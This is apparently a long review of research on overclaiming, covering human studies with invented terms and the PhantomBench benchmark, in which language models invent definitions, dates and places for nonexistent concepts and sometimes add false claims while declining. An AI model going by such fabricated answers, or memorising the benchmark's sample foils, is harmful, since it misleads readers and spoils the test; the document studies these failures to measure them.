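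If bluffing explained the whole link between self-perceived expertise and overclaiming, and the warning halved the bluffing, half of the link would remain. A comparison of two groups of 49 people would usually fail to detect a drop in the correlation from .50 without the warning to .25 with it. So although a study of this size can show that self-perceived experts still overclaim after a warning, it cannot rule out that the warning changed how much more they overclaim than other people.

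Paulhus and colleagues found the same pattern with narcissism, which correlated with overclaiming whether or not they had warned the students. Because the pattern appears both with a trait close to vanity and with confidence in a subject, it is weak evidence about people's motives.

A study with incentives provides better evidence of sincerity. *Learning More Than You Can Know* (Atir and Dunning, 2025) compared students who had taken an introductory finance class with students from another class. Under incentives, the finance students were more confident that they could answer questions about invented finance terms. An insincere answer on a questionnaire usually has no consequences, but incentives can give people a reason to report what they believe. Most self-perceived experts who are not competing for anything therefore probably believe their claims.

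### The geography quiz

The researchers changed people's sense of their own expertise in only one of the five studies, Study 4. They randomly assigned participants to an easy quiz about famous American cities, a difficult quiz about very obscure places, or no quiz. The Association for Psychological Science reports that people who took the easy quiz then rated their general knowledge of geography higher than the other two groups did. All three groups then rated their knowledge of real and invented places, and those who had taken the easy quiz were more likely than the others to claim knowledge of invented places such as Cashmere, Oregon.

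Because the researchers assigned the quizzes at random, the groups should have started out about equally knowledgeable about geography, vain, and careless. The feeling of expertise also came before the claims. Study 4 therefore supports a causal effect, unlike the other four studies. However, the researchers split its participants among three groups, so each comparison is less precise than the total number of participants would suggest.

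People in all three groups recognised real places such as Philadelphia and the National Mall. This does not establish whether the easy quiz impaired their ability to tell real places from invented ones or only lowered their threshold for claiming knowledge. Nearly everyone already claims to know these real places, so a lower threshold would barely change the hit rate. For example, if a group claims 98 per cent of the real places and 20 per cent of the invented ones, lowering its threshold enough to raise the false-alarm rate to 30 per cent would raise its hit rate only to about 99 per cent. Researchers would need to include real places that many people do not know to distinguish between the two explanations.

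A quiz may change more than people's opinion of their own knowledge. Questions about famous cities bring American place names to mind, which may make the next American-sounding name seem familiar. Someone who has just answered a series of questions correctly may also be more reluctant to admit that she has never heard of Cashmere than someone who has failed a hard quiz, because she has a good record to protect. Random assignment does not rule out either explanation, because the quiz itself would cause the difference.

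The result concerns a boost to self-perceived expertise, so it does not show that people overclaim less when they feel less expert than usual. To show that, an experimenter would have to find that people claim to know fewer invented places after a hard quiz than after no quiz.

### Familiar and obscure neighbours

The real terms on a list can affect how expert people feel, much as a quiz can. A person may recognise "bond", "debt" and "annuity" but not "hurdle rate" or "realized volatility". In *When do people claim to know the unknowable?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2025) found that people claimed more knowledge of foils, such as "rule of dividend yield" and "reversed index", when the real terms on the same list were well known. According to the journal OBHDP, seven studies in a variety of contexts supported the researchers' account.

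The effect could plausibly have gone the other way. People might have claimed to know "reversed index" less often when it appeared beside "bond", a term almost everyone knows, because it would look strange by contrast. Beside "hurdle rate", it might have looked no odder than the rest of the list. If such contrasts occurred, a stronger effect outweighed them.

Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning attribute the effect to self-inference, meaning that people draw a conclusion about themselves from what they have just recognised and then apply it to the next item. Someone reading the familiar list would reason roughly as follows:

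1. I know what a bond, a debt and an annuity are.
2. So I know a good deal about finance.
3. "Reversed index" seems to be a finance term.
4. So I probably know what a reversed index is.

People need not go through these steps deliberately. Fradera describes the team's earlier idea that overclaiming comes from a "feeling of knowing", the sense that one knows something, which can arise without retrieving it from memory. On the self-inference account, a high opinion of one's knowledge of finance helps to produce that feeling. (A term's parts can also make it feel familiar, as "toxin" does in "meta-toxins".)

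With real terms, this reasoning often works. If someone knows nine of ten finance terms chosen at random from a textbook, she probably knows the eleventh as well. It fails here because a researcher chose the terms. Nearly everyone knows "bond", so knowing it is weak evidence of how much finance a person knows, and the second step already overestimates her knowledge. The last step then treats the foil as another term from the textbook. A person confident in her knowledge could instead reason that, since she knows finance so well and has never come across a reversed index, it may not exist. The first four steps lead to a false claim only if she doesn't think of this objection or isn't persuaded by it.

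The researchers supported the account with a mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Suppose that the familiar list raises people's ratings of their own financial knowledge by 0.5 points, and that among people who read the same list, each additional point of self-rated knowledge goes with 0.4 points more claimed knowledge of the foils. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.2 points. If people who read the familiar list claim 0.3 points more knowledge of the foils in total, self-rated knowledge accounts for two thirds of the effect, and the remaining 0.1 has some other source. (These numbers are invented to show the calculation.)

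The 0.5 in the multiplication is more trustworthy than the 0.4. It is a causal effect, because the experimenter assigns the lists at random, whereas the 0.4 is only a correlation among people who read the same list. If some people give higher ratings to everything, they will rate both their own knowledge and the foils higher, and the analysis will overestimate the role of self-inference. Study 4 helps because the easy quiz raised self-perceived expertise before people saw the list of places. But the quiz has the same weakness as the familiar list, since both give people a run of easy items as well as a better opinion of themselves.

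People could also draw a conclusion about the term instead of about themselves. Someone who sees "reversed index" listed with bonds and annuities may assume that it is just as common and that she must have come across it. This would make her more likely to claim to know it, even if her opinion of her financial knowledge stayed the same. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by telling people beforehand that the list mixes common and rare terms. This warning should largely remove the effect of the familiar terms if people are judging how common the term is, but not if they are judging their own knowledge.

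A difference in overclaiming between two lists can come from either list. Easy terms such as "bonds" and "annuities" may make people feel expert, or hard terms such as "hurdle rates" may make them feel they know little. A third list of moderately difficult terms would show how much each list contributes.

### Introductory courses

Teaching also changes people's sense of their own expertise. Atir and Dunning asked students to rate their knowledge of real and invented terms before and after a semester of introductory finance. By the end, they claimed 56 per cent more knowledge of the invented finance terms, while students in a class on another topic claimed only 8 per cent more. These figures come from *Students Leave Intro Courses Thinking They Know More Than They Do* (2025), a press release from INFORMS, which publishes the journal *Management Science*. Students may have recognised invented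 terms from the first questionnaire, but the small rise in the other class suggests that this explains little of the finance students' increase.

The 56 per cent is a relative increase, so its practical meaning depends on the students' initial ratings. A student whose average rating of the foils rose from 0.50 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 6 would show the same increase while still claiming very little knowledge. In a second study, with a class on psychology and law, students' overclaiming also rose and was still elevated two years later.

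Students choose their courses, so those who took finance may have differed from the others in ways that affected how their confidence developed. Atir and Dunning therefore ran two experiments that randomly assigned online participants to a brief lesson on GPS or on a control topic. The GPS group claimed more knowledge of invented GPS terms. They were also more confident about real GPS material that the lesson had not covered, even when the researchers adjusted for test scores.

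Unlike the geography quiz, a lesson teaches people something new. Atir and Dunning offer two explanations for its effect. One is self-perceived expertise, as with the quiz. The other is schematic fit, meaning that learners acquire a rough framework into which an unfamiliar term seems to fit. A person who has just learned that GPS receivers compare signals from several satellites can think of a plausible meaning for almost any phrase with "signal" in it. She then has a specific but wrong idea of what the foil means, whereas a person who relies on self-inference may only assume that she would know the meaning if she thought about it. The course studies therefore show that a little instruction increases overclaiming, but they isolate the effect of feeling expert less well than the geography quiz does.

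### Confidence about landing a plane

A similar effect occurs with practical skills. Jordan, Zajac and colleagues (2022), in *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence*, asked people online to imagine that they were the only person left to land a small commuter plane after its pilot was incapacitated. Some then watched a silent video, 3 minutes and 44 seconds long, of a landing. The camera was at the back of the flight deck, so viewers could not properly see what the pilots' hands were doing. A retired pilot who had trained others called the video "100% useless".

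Participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that they could land the plane without dying, and that they could land it as well as a pilot. After exclusions, the first experiment had 198 participants and the second had 582. The question about dying always came first in the first experiment, while the order varied in the second. The table gives the average ratings.

| Experiment and first question | Without dying: video | Without dying: no video | As well as a pilot: video | As well as a pilot: no video |
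|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, dying first | 38 | 29 | 25 | 16 |
| Second experiment, dying first | 39 | 29 | 23 | 14 |
| Second experiment, pilot first | 30 | 29 | 22 | 24 |

The video raised confidence by 8 to 10 points when people first considered landing without dying, but made almost no difference when they first compared themselves with a pilot. Jordan and colleagues suggest that the comparison reminded people how much skill a landing requires. They had not predicted this order effect, and the evidence for it is only moderately strong, with p values of .04 and .06 for confidence in surviving, depending on the method of analysis. They also combined the two experiments and found an increase of 9.3 points, but this figure includes only the people who answered the question about dying first. Across both orders, the increase in the second experiment was 5.4 points.

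These results loosely fit self-inference, in that people receive a little material that seems relevant and conclude that they can do something they have no training for. Jordan and colleagues explain the effect differently. They think the video makes it easier to think about and picture landing a plane, and that people mistake this ease for ability. On this account, viewers need not first decide that they know a lot about flying.

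The evidence for this explanation is mixed. People who watched the video did not, on average, find it easier to imagine landing the plane than those who had not watched it. But people who found it easier to imagine were more confident of surviving, and this relationship was stronger among those who had watched the video (correlations of .57 in the first experiment and .43 in the second, in absolute value) than among those who had not (.18 and .26). Both groups gave nearly the same high rating to the expertise that a landing requires, about 4.4 out of 5 in the first experiment. They knew that landing a plane is difficult but apparently did not apply this knowledge when they judged themselves.

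Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not include an unrelated video. People who see a landing just before they answer questions about landing may assume that the researchers meant it to help, and so raise their ratings. The experiments also had no equivalent of a foil. An experienced pilot put the chance of surviving such a landing at 10 to 15 per cent, so a person who answers 30 per cent is probably overconfident, but she has not claimed to know something that does not exist.

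Jordan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people become less confident that they understand a complicated process when they try to explain it step by step. An overclaiming study could similarly ask half of the participants to write down what "annualized credit" means before they rate their knowledge of it. If self-inference gives participants only a vague assumption that they know the term, trying to define it should reduce their claims. The reduction should be smaller if overclaiming comes from schematic fit, because people who have guessed a meaning will have something to write.

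### Replications by other researchers

Atir and Dunning worked on all the overclaiming experiments described here that changed people's sense of expertise. Rosenzweig joined them on the 2015 and 2025 papers about self-perceived expertise and context. Independent replications of these experiments are hard to find. The team's results are consistent, and its 2024 analysis of 17 of its studies again found that self-perceived experts overclaim more. But studies from one team often share materials, recruitment methods and analysis choices, so the same mistake could affect several of them.

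Other researchers have mostly reported correlations, such as the links between mathematical confidence and overclaiming in the PISA data and in the study by Keller and colleagues. Because these findings come from other countries and age groups, they make it unlikely that the results of the American studies of self-perceived expertise were due to chance. They do not show whether changing people's self-perceived expertise changes what they claim to know.

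The geography quiz would be the most useful experiment for another team to repeat, because it is short and inexpensive to run, and a larger sample would allow a proper comparison between the hard quiz and no quiz. If the new list also included real places that only some people know, the researchers could calculate d′ and c for each group. They could then test whether feeling expert makes people worse at recognising which places are real or only more willing to claim they know them.

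## Whether real knowledge protects people from overclaiming

The 2015 studies found that people who feel expert overclaim more, but popular accounts often reported that experts do. The British Psychological Society, for example, told its readers that experts "have a particular vulnerability that puts them at risk of overclaiming". The headline of Business Insider's *The surprising danger of becoming an expert in your field* makes the same mistake, although the article correctly refers to self-proclaimed experts. The finance result in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* compares people who know the same amount about finance but differ in how much they think they know, so it doesn't show whether learning more finance leads someone to claim more or fewer invented terms.

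### The evidence that knowledge reduces overclaiming

Atir and colleagues (2024) asked whether people who know more about a topic are better at telling what they know from what they don't. They first pooled 17 of their own studies in an internal meta-analysis. The more a person knew about a topic, the less likely they were to claim knowledge of nonexistent terms in it. Pooling is useful here because weak relationships are hard to detect in single studies. For example, detecting a true correlation of −.10 four times out of five requires nearly 800 participants.

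Carelessness could also produce such a correlation. Someone who clicks through a survey without reading will do badly on the knowledge test and claim many of the foils, so low knowledge and high overclaiming will go together even if neither affects the other. Atir and colleagues also compared experts with novices in medicine and in developmental psychology, whose knowledge presumably differs far more than that of ordinary survey participants. But professionals may also differ from novices in age, education and patience with questionnaires. The researchers dealt better with such differences in an experiment that manipulated expertise, and its results also supported the conclusion that knowledge protects people from overclaiming.

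Atir and colleagues call the protection "modest". In the abstract, they give no effect size and do not state whether the estimates hold self-perceived expertise constant. The second omission matters because knowledge can reduce overclaiming among people who feel equally expert without making experts as a group overclaim less than novices.

Knowledge protected people from overclaiming most when they considered themselves experts. One possible reason is that people can reject a term like "reversed index" for being unfamiliar only if they know the field and believe that they know it.

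The pattern could also have a duller cause. People who feel inexpert may claim so few foils that knowledge has little left to prevent. Suppose that learning about a subject makes its foils feel 0.3 standard deviations less familiar and leaves everyone's threshold where it was. In a group that used to claim 30 per cent of the foils, the false-alarm rate falls to about 20 per cent. In a group that used to claim 5 per cent, it falls only to about 3 per cent. Knowledge has done the same work in both groups, yet the protection looks about four times as large in the first. (These figures are invented.)

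### How knowledge and confidence can cancel out

Knowledge may lower overclaiming directly, because a knowledgeable person recognises more of what exists, and raise it indirectly, because she also comes to think of herself as an expert. A path model puts a number on each influence and adds them up. The numbers below are invented for illustration, with every quantity in standard deviations:

- One unit more knowledge raises self-perceived expertise by 0.5.
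- One unit more self-perceived expertise raises overclaiming by 0.4.
- One unit more knowledge lowers overclaiming directly by 0.2.

To get the indirect effect of knowledge, multiply the two numbers along its route, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The total effect adds the direct one:

0.5 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0

If doctors know two units more medicine than a group of students and rate themselves one unit higher, their higher self-rating raises their overclaiming by 0.4 and their extra knowledge lowers it by 0.4. A simple comparison of the two groups would find no difference, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that medical knowledge has no bearing on overclaiming. A researcher using this model can get four different answers, depending on what she compares and what she holds constant.

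| People who differ by one unit in | What the researcher holds constant | Difference in overclaiming |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Self-perceived expertise | −0.2 |
| Knowledge | Nothing | 0 |
| Self-perceived expertise | Knowledge | +0.4 |
| Self-perceived expertise | Nothing | +0.3 |

The last figure is 0.3 because people who rate themselves one unit higher also know, on average, half a unit more, which lowers their overclaiming by 0.1. A study that measured only self-ratings would therefore correctly find that people who rate themselves as more expert overclaim more, while a study that measured only knowledge would correctly find no relationship between knowledge and overclaiming.

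In reality, the influences may not cancel exactly. If a unit of knowledge raised self-perceived expertise by only 0.3, the total effect would be 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.2 = −0.08, and experts would overclaim slightly less than novices. If it raised self-perceived expertise by 0.8, the total effect would be +0.12, and experts would overclaim slightly more.

The second case resembles an introductory course, after which students claimed to know more invented terms than before. Atir and Dunning conclude that introductory education "does not necessarily improve learners' skills at identifying lack of knowledge". Beginners may gain confidence faster than the knowledge they need to reject invented terms. Because of schematic fit, even the direct effect of learning may be to increase their overclaiming. Further learning could reverse this, which would reconcile the course results with the protection that Atir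 and colleagues found in 2024. To find out whether and when it does, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first lesson to professional competence. INFORMS reports that the researchers advise teachers to use low-stakes quizzes, have students explain things to one another, and discuss openly what the course leaves out. In the path model, such measures would mainly weaken the link between knowledge and self-perceived expertise.

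That link is not obvious, since a common view holds that the more people learn, the more they notice what they don't know. Hansson, Buratti and Allwood (2017), in *Experts' and Novices' Perception of Ignorance and Knowledge in Different Research Disciplines*, tested this view at Swedish universities with 380 experts, who had doctorates, and 401 students of history, medicine, physics and psychology. Participants estimated how much they knew, or did not know, out of everything there is to know in their discipline, including what nobody has yet discovered. The researchers expected the experts to report more ignorance than the students, but they reported less. In the second of two studies the averages were about 26 per cent for the experts and 16 per cent for the students. (The printed table labels these figures as ignorance, but they fit the reported result only as ratings of knowledge.)

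The gap is a little under 0.6 standard deviations, which is small for people separated by a doctorate and often by decades of research. Self-perceived expertise may therefore rise slowly at the upper end of a field. However, Hansson and colleagues did not test what anyone knew, and only about a fifth of the people they invited completed the first survey.

### Automatic and deliberate judgements

Atir and colleagues also found that more knowledgeable people judged more automatically whether they knew a term, and that automatic judgement was associated with less false familiarity and more accurate recognition. People who knew less tended to deliberate, and the researchers suggest that deliberating may lead them to find nonexistent terms familiar.

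The biological foil "meta-toxins" shows how this could happen. A biologist may simply find that the word calls nothing to mind, and choose "never heard of it". Someone with less biology might pause over the same word and go through steps like these:

1. A toxin is a poison that a living thing makes.
2. "Meta" could have to do with metabolism.
3. A meta-toxin could then be a poison that the body makes when it breaks something down.
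4. That sounds like something from a biology lesson, so I have probably come across it.

The first three steps produce a reasonable guess at what the word would mean if it existed. The mistake comes in the last step, when the person confuses a meaning she has just worked out with one she remembers. The more she thinks, the more she produces that could feel like memory. This explanation overlaps with schematic fit, because a person needs some knowledge of biology to get past the first step.

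The evidence for this part of the paper is correlational, and the researchers cautiously write that deliberating people are "potentially thinking their way into false familiarity". Familiarity could instead cause the deliberation, since people may stop to think about a foil that already feels faintly familiar but can dismiss a wholly strange one at once. Knowledge could also produce both the speed and the accuracy, without either affecting the other. An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving some participants only a second or two for each term. If deliberation creates false familiarity, the time limit should reduce false claims, especially among people who know a little.

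A time limit might also have the opposite effect. In the German survey on invented organisations, the people who answered fastest were the most likely to give an opinion. People may answer quickly because they recognise terms easily or because they want to finish the survey, and speed should go with accuracy only in the first case. It would therefore be premature to advise people to go with their first instinct, especially if they know little about the subject.

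### Confidence in right and wrong answers

Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, tested whether people notice when their answers are wrong, whereas foils test whether people notice that they don't know a term. Experts and nonexperts answered questions on climate science, psychological statistics and investment, and rated how certain they were of each answer.

*'Trust Me, I'm an Expert'* (Dinerstein, 2024), a commentary for an American advocacy group on science and health, reproduces some of the questions. In one, an investor puts up $500 to buy $1,000 worth of stock on margin, the stock falls by half, and the investor sells. Participants chose whether about $500, $250 or nothing was left of the original money. The correct answer is nothing, because the $500 from the sale goes to repay the loan. Another question was whether a p value of 0.03 means that the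 null hypothesis has a 3 per cent chance of being true. It does not, because the p value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true.

Overconfidence is average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers. By this measure, experts were less overconfident than nonexperts overall. Experts were more confident than nonexperts in their correct answers, but they were also at least as confident in their wrong answers as nonexperts were in theirs.

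| | Expert | Nonexpert |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Average confidence when right | 90% | 75% |
| Average confidence when wrong | 75% | 70% |
| Average confidence overall | 87% | 73% |
| Overconfidence | 7 points | 13 points |

Experts are less overconfident overall only because they are right more often. When they are wrong, they are more confident than nonexperts. *The overconfidence game*, a summary by the John Templeton Foundation, which funded the study, reports that the experts' larger number of correct answers explained their lower overconfidence. Dinerstein adds that their advantage disappeared when the researchers accounted for question difficulty. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones, and the same question is usually easier for an expert.

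Whether to make this adjustment depends on the question. A client choosing a financial adviser cares how often the adviser's confidence will mislead him, which depends partly on how often the adviser is right. The adjusted comparison is more relevant to whether expertise gives people special insight into their own mistakes, and in that comparison the experts did no better than others.

Han and Dunning used two measures of how well confidence tracks correctness. Yates' Separation is average confidence when right minus average confidence when wrong, which gives 15 points for the expert in the table and 5 for the nonexpert. Murphy's Resolution groups answers by how confident the person was, and measures how far the share of correct answers in each group departs from the person's overall share:

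Resolution = (1/N) Σ nₖ(aₖ − a)²

Here N is the number of answers, nₖ the number given at confidence level k, aₖ the share of those that were right, and a the share right overall. Suppose someone answers ten questions at 90 per cent confidence and gets nine right, then answers another ten at 60 per cent confidence and gets five right. Overall she is right 70 per cent of the time. The share right in each group differs from that by 0.2, so her resolution is half of 0.2² plus half of 0.2², or 0.04. If she had got seven right in each group, her resolution would be zero, because her more confident answers would be no more likely to be right.

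The experts' resolution was about as low as the nonexperts'. However, resolution cannot exceed a(1 − a), where a is the proportion of answers that are correct. The maximum is therefore 0.16 for someone who gets 80 per cent right and 0.24 for someone who gets 60 per cent right. An expert with the same resolution as a nonexpert may be closer to the highest score she could get.

The comparison of wrong answers has a similar problem. Nonexperts often guess, and people who know they are guessing report low confidence, which lowers nonexperts' average confidence in their errors. Experts guess less, so a larger share of their errors comes from definite but mistaken views. Han and Dunning write that expertise "conceals awareness of what one does not know". Their results show that experts are highly confident in the errors they still make, but not that becoming an expert made anyone more confident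 in an error they would have made anyway.

### Fewer errors, held with more confidence

Experts can therefore be better than others at telling real terms from invented ones and still be very sure of the invented terms they accept. Suppose a nonexpert claims to know 60 per cent of the real terms in a field and 30 per cent of the foils, while an expert claims 90 per cent and 15 per cent. The expert's d′ is 2.32 and the nonexpert's is 0.78. These scores don't limit how confident the expert can be about the 15 per cent, because confidence in errors concerns only the foils she has already accepted.

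The foils an expert accepts are also unlikely to be a representative sample of all foils. She will reject most foils that merely sound technical, but may accept one that closely resembles a term she knows well, as "proper number" resembles "real number". She could then perhaps explain the real term correctly, whereas a nonexpert who accepts the same foil may have only a vague sense of having seen the words.

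Experts may be more confident in their wrong answers to Han and Dunning's questions, which cover real material, than they would be about foils. Many people have learned the wrong definition of a p value, some of them from a teacher or a textbook, and repeating it for years could make them surer of it. Hardly anyone has learned a wrong definition of "meta-toxins", because a researcher invented the word.

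Other studies disagree about how confident knowledgeable people are when they are wrong. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* reports a pattern close to Han and Dunning's. In exercises on vaccine efficacy and p values, clinicians who judged fewer than 4 of 12 claims correctly were less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Those who did better were very confident in both. *Skill and self-knowledge* also found that more skilled people were more confident, even when the researchers gave right and wrong answers equal weight so that a high score could not by itself raise average confidence. On that measure, the expert in the table above would score 82.5 and the nonexpert 72.5. The least skilled people were still too confident, given that their scores were barely above chance.

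*The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* found that people who did better on its test were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong, while those who did worse had fairly low confidence throughout. The subject matter may partly explain why this result is more favourable to knowledge than the one for clinicians. Clinicians encounter p values in their training and reading, and can pick up a standard misinterpretation along with the term. Where no such misinterpretation is common, a knowledgeable person who gets a question wrong is more likely to have been unsure of the answer.

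## Controlled tests of language models with invented terms

Psychologists write foils by hand, so their lists are short. The PISA survey had three foils and the Over-Claiming Questionnaire had thirty. Jung and Gonen used a program to generate the 62,411 invented concepts in PhantomBench, which they published in June 2026. They tested 21 language models on all or part of it. With so many foils, one badly chosen term hardly affects the result, but a fault in the program can affect thousands of terms.

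### Building the foils

PhantomBench has two kinds of concept. A term is an abstract concept that specialists use, such as "nuclear chemistry". An entity is the name of one particular thing or event, such as the conference "Computational Methods in Systems Biology". To make a term, the program takes three steps:

1. It collects all the words that occur in a list of real terms from one field.
2. It blends pairs of these words. It cuts each word at a common prefix or suffix, so that the pieces still look natural, and joins the start of one to the end of the other. "Enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule".
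3. It replaces half the words in a real term with words from the enlarged collection. "Nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry".

The collection still includes the original words, so many of the invented terms, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "hemophilia lymphoma", contain no blended word.

The program invents names for entities by joining a phrase that appears in many names with one that appears in few. For example, it joins "Methods in", which is common in conference names, with "Intelligent Human", which is not, to make "Methods in Intelligent Human". The same procedure produced the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" and the "Dock Hill miners' strike".

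Some of these combinations are bound to exist already. Jung and Gonen therefore searched for each one in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens from web pages, academic publications, books, encyclopaedias and computer code. They searched with four patterns of capital letters and discarded every candidate that occurred even once. According to their table of sources, 36,901 terms and 25,510 entities remained. (Their text gives 25,890 entities, which does not fit the total.)

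More than three quarters of the terms come from a single medical dataset. However, Jung and Gonen give each of their 17 source categories equal weight in the averages, so 300 invented natural disasters count for as much as 28,347 invented medical terms.

Two people rated a sample of the concepts for plausibility on a five-point scale. Invented terms averaged 3.89 and rare real ones 3.50, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is weak evidence that the invented terms are as plausible as real ones, because the sample included only ten rare real terms and the raters agreed on plausibility barely more often than expected by chance. The raters also found the invented terms less specific than real ones (2.64 against 3.62).

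### Asking whether a term exists and asking what it means

The program inserts each concept into ready-made questions. Some ask whether the concept exists, as in "Does the term 'X' actually exist?" or "Have you heard of the term 'X'?", and are similar to the items people answer in the Over-Claiming Questionnaire. Others presuppose that it exists and ask what it means, when it appeared, or where it comes from.

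Six small open models answered questions about the whole set. The number before the B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The table shows the models' hallucination rates in per cent.

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 7.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 13.8 | 10.3 |
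| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 20.8 | 16.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8 | 50.5 | 23.7 | 38.5 | 33.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.5 | 73.3 |
| All six | 16.2 | 33.4 | 22.0 | 28.7 | 25.1 |

Every model hallucinated more often when asked what a concept means than when asked whether it exists. The average rate across the six models doubled, from 16.2 to 33.4 per cent. Gemma 3 12B raised both averages substantially, but the rate still more than doubled without it, from 10.2 to 22.8 per cent.

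Jung and Gonen conclude that models are more likely to fabricate when a question presupposes that the concept exists, but the results for dates and places complicate this explanation. "When did 'X' first emerge?" presupposes at least as much as "What does 'X' mean?", yet it led to fewer hallucinations in all six models. Llama 3.1 8B even did better on questions about dates than on questions about existence. This is probably due in part to the scoring rule, which counts a reply that no date is on record as an abstention even if the reply treats the concept as real. Jung and Gonen also suggest that a date or a place has to be specific, whereas many different answers can pass as a definition. Consistent with this, models abstained less often when asked about a term's etymology, its uses or its relation to other concepts, which leave plenty of room for invention.

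Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also showed a wide gap between existence and meaning. On a subset of 1,060 terms, its hallucination rate was 2.8 per cent for existence and 35.0 per cent for meaning. It rarely confirmed that a term existed when asked directly, but it explained about a third of the same terms when the question assumed they existed. For entities, the rates were nearly the same, at 29.3 per cent for existence and 28.6 per cent for meaning. This may be because a blended word like "entermolecule" is easier to recognise as invented than a name like "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", which consists of ordinary words and resembles the names of many real festivals.

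Among the other models tested on subsets, neither the larger ones nor those specialised in medicine or law abstained more reliably than the rest.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and developers and users can often set how much they write, called the reasoning budget. Jung and Gonen tested GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. When asked whether a term exists, GPT-OSS had a hallucination rate of 4.1 per cent (at the low reasoning setting) and DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 9.4 per cent. When asked what the same terms mean, they hallucinated in 54.8 and 67.0 per cent of replies, respectively.

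Jung and Gonen report that reasoning models hallucinate more than others. However, the models they compare also differ in maker, size and training, and Gemma 3 12B, which they do not class as a reasoning model, did worse than both reasoning models on meaning. They cite stronger evidence from AbstentionBench, which tested models on many kinds of unanswerable question and found that training for reasoning made them worse at abstaining.

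A larger budget did not make GPT-OSS worse. The table gives its results on invented terms at the low and medium settings.

| Question | Low: hallucination rate | Medium: hallucination rate | Medium: replies finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 4.1% | 2.4% | 97.9% |
| Meaning | 54.8% | 41.0% | 80.5% |
| Date | 55.0% | 30.5% | 51.0% |
| Place | 72.7% | 43.9% | 24.5% |

The last column matters because the hallucination rates cover only finished replies. At the medium setting, GPT-OSS often reached the length limit before giving an answer, while at the low setting it finished almost every time. If every unfinished reply about meaning had ended in a hallucination, the medium rate would have been about 53 per cent, still slightly below the low setting's. For places, the medium rate could have been anywhere from 11 to 86 per cent, depending on how many of the unfinished replies would have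 ended in a hallucination. The extra reasoning therefore reduced hallucinations about meaning, but it is unclear whether it did so for places. At the high setting, the model finished only about a quarter of its replies on existence and under 4 per cent of the others, too few for Jung and Gonen to report a rate.

The unfinished replies take up the user's time without giving an answer, but they contain no false definition. A system could turn them into abstentions by cutting the model off and reporting that it had found nothing.

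### Common and rare real concepts

Jung and Gonen also asked eight models about real concepts. They called a concept common if it occurred at least 500 times in Dolma and rare if it occurred at most 15 times. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, the three models with the lowest hallucination rates in the first table, tended to abstain more than the others on common concepts.

How much their high threshold matters depends on the hit rate. Suppose that Mistral 7B, with a hallucination rate of 33.9 per cent, answers 95 per cent of questions about common concepts. Its d′ is then 2.06. Llama 3.1 8B, with a hallucination rate of 7.3 per cent, would have to answer about 73 per cent of those questions to reach the same d′. If it answered more, it would be better than Mistral at separating real concepts from invented ones, and if it answered fewer, it would be worse, despite a hallucination rate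 less than a quarter as high. (The hit rates here are invented.)

The rare concepts served to check whether models treat rare and invented concepts alike. If they do, a test with invented concepts can stand in for one with rare concepts. Someone who consults a model about an obscure disease needs to know whether it will admit ignorance. Testing this on a large scale is hard because someone has to establish the truth about every disease in the test, whereas any information a model gives about an invented concept is false by design.

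To check this, Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates in 64 settings, one for each combination of eight models, four kinds of question, and two kinds of concept (terms and entities). Abstention on invented concepts correlated .755 with abstention on rare ones, accounting for 57 per cent of the variation between settings, but only .322 with abstention on common ones, accounting for 10 per cent. The 64 settings come from only eight models, so they carry less information than 64 independent measurements would.

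The correlation concerns only whether a model answers, so PhantomBench can indicate how readily a model will answer questions about obscure things. Measuring how many of those answers are false requires another test.

The wording of abstentions supports the same conclusion. A model that abstains may admit ignorance, presume that the concept exists, suggest a typing error, ask for context, or guess the meaning from the term's parts. For most models, the mix of these replies was similar for invented and rare concepts but noticeably different for common ones. Jung and Gonen count a guess from the term's parts as an abstention as long as the model presents it as a guess. A person might use the same kind of guess to convince herself that she recognises "meta-toxins".

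### False statements in replies that abstain

A reply can reject the invented concept and still mislead the reader. Jung and Gonen found false information in 11 of the 23 abstaining replies that made specific claims about related things.

One example is the "Delta Air train crash", which never happened. Gemma 3 12B treated it as real and identified it as a "North Tarrytown train disaster" in New York. Qwen 3 8B replied that no such event appeared to be well documented, but falsely added that a train derailment near Atlanta's airport had briefly grounded a Delta plane in 2017. A benchmark with a yes-or-no verdict gives Qwen's reply full credit, yet a reader may trust the false claim more because the reply began cautiously.

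### What the corpus search and the judge can miss

A concept that does not appear in Dolma may still be real. The collection stops in 2023, so newer terms are missing. The search matches only the exact words in the exact order, so it could miss a real condition that doctors write with a hyphen or an extra word. The 62,411 concepts are too many to check by hand, and Jung and Gonen acknowledge that some may exist.

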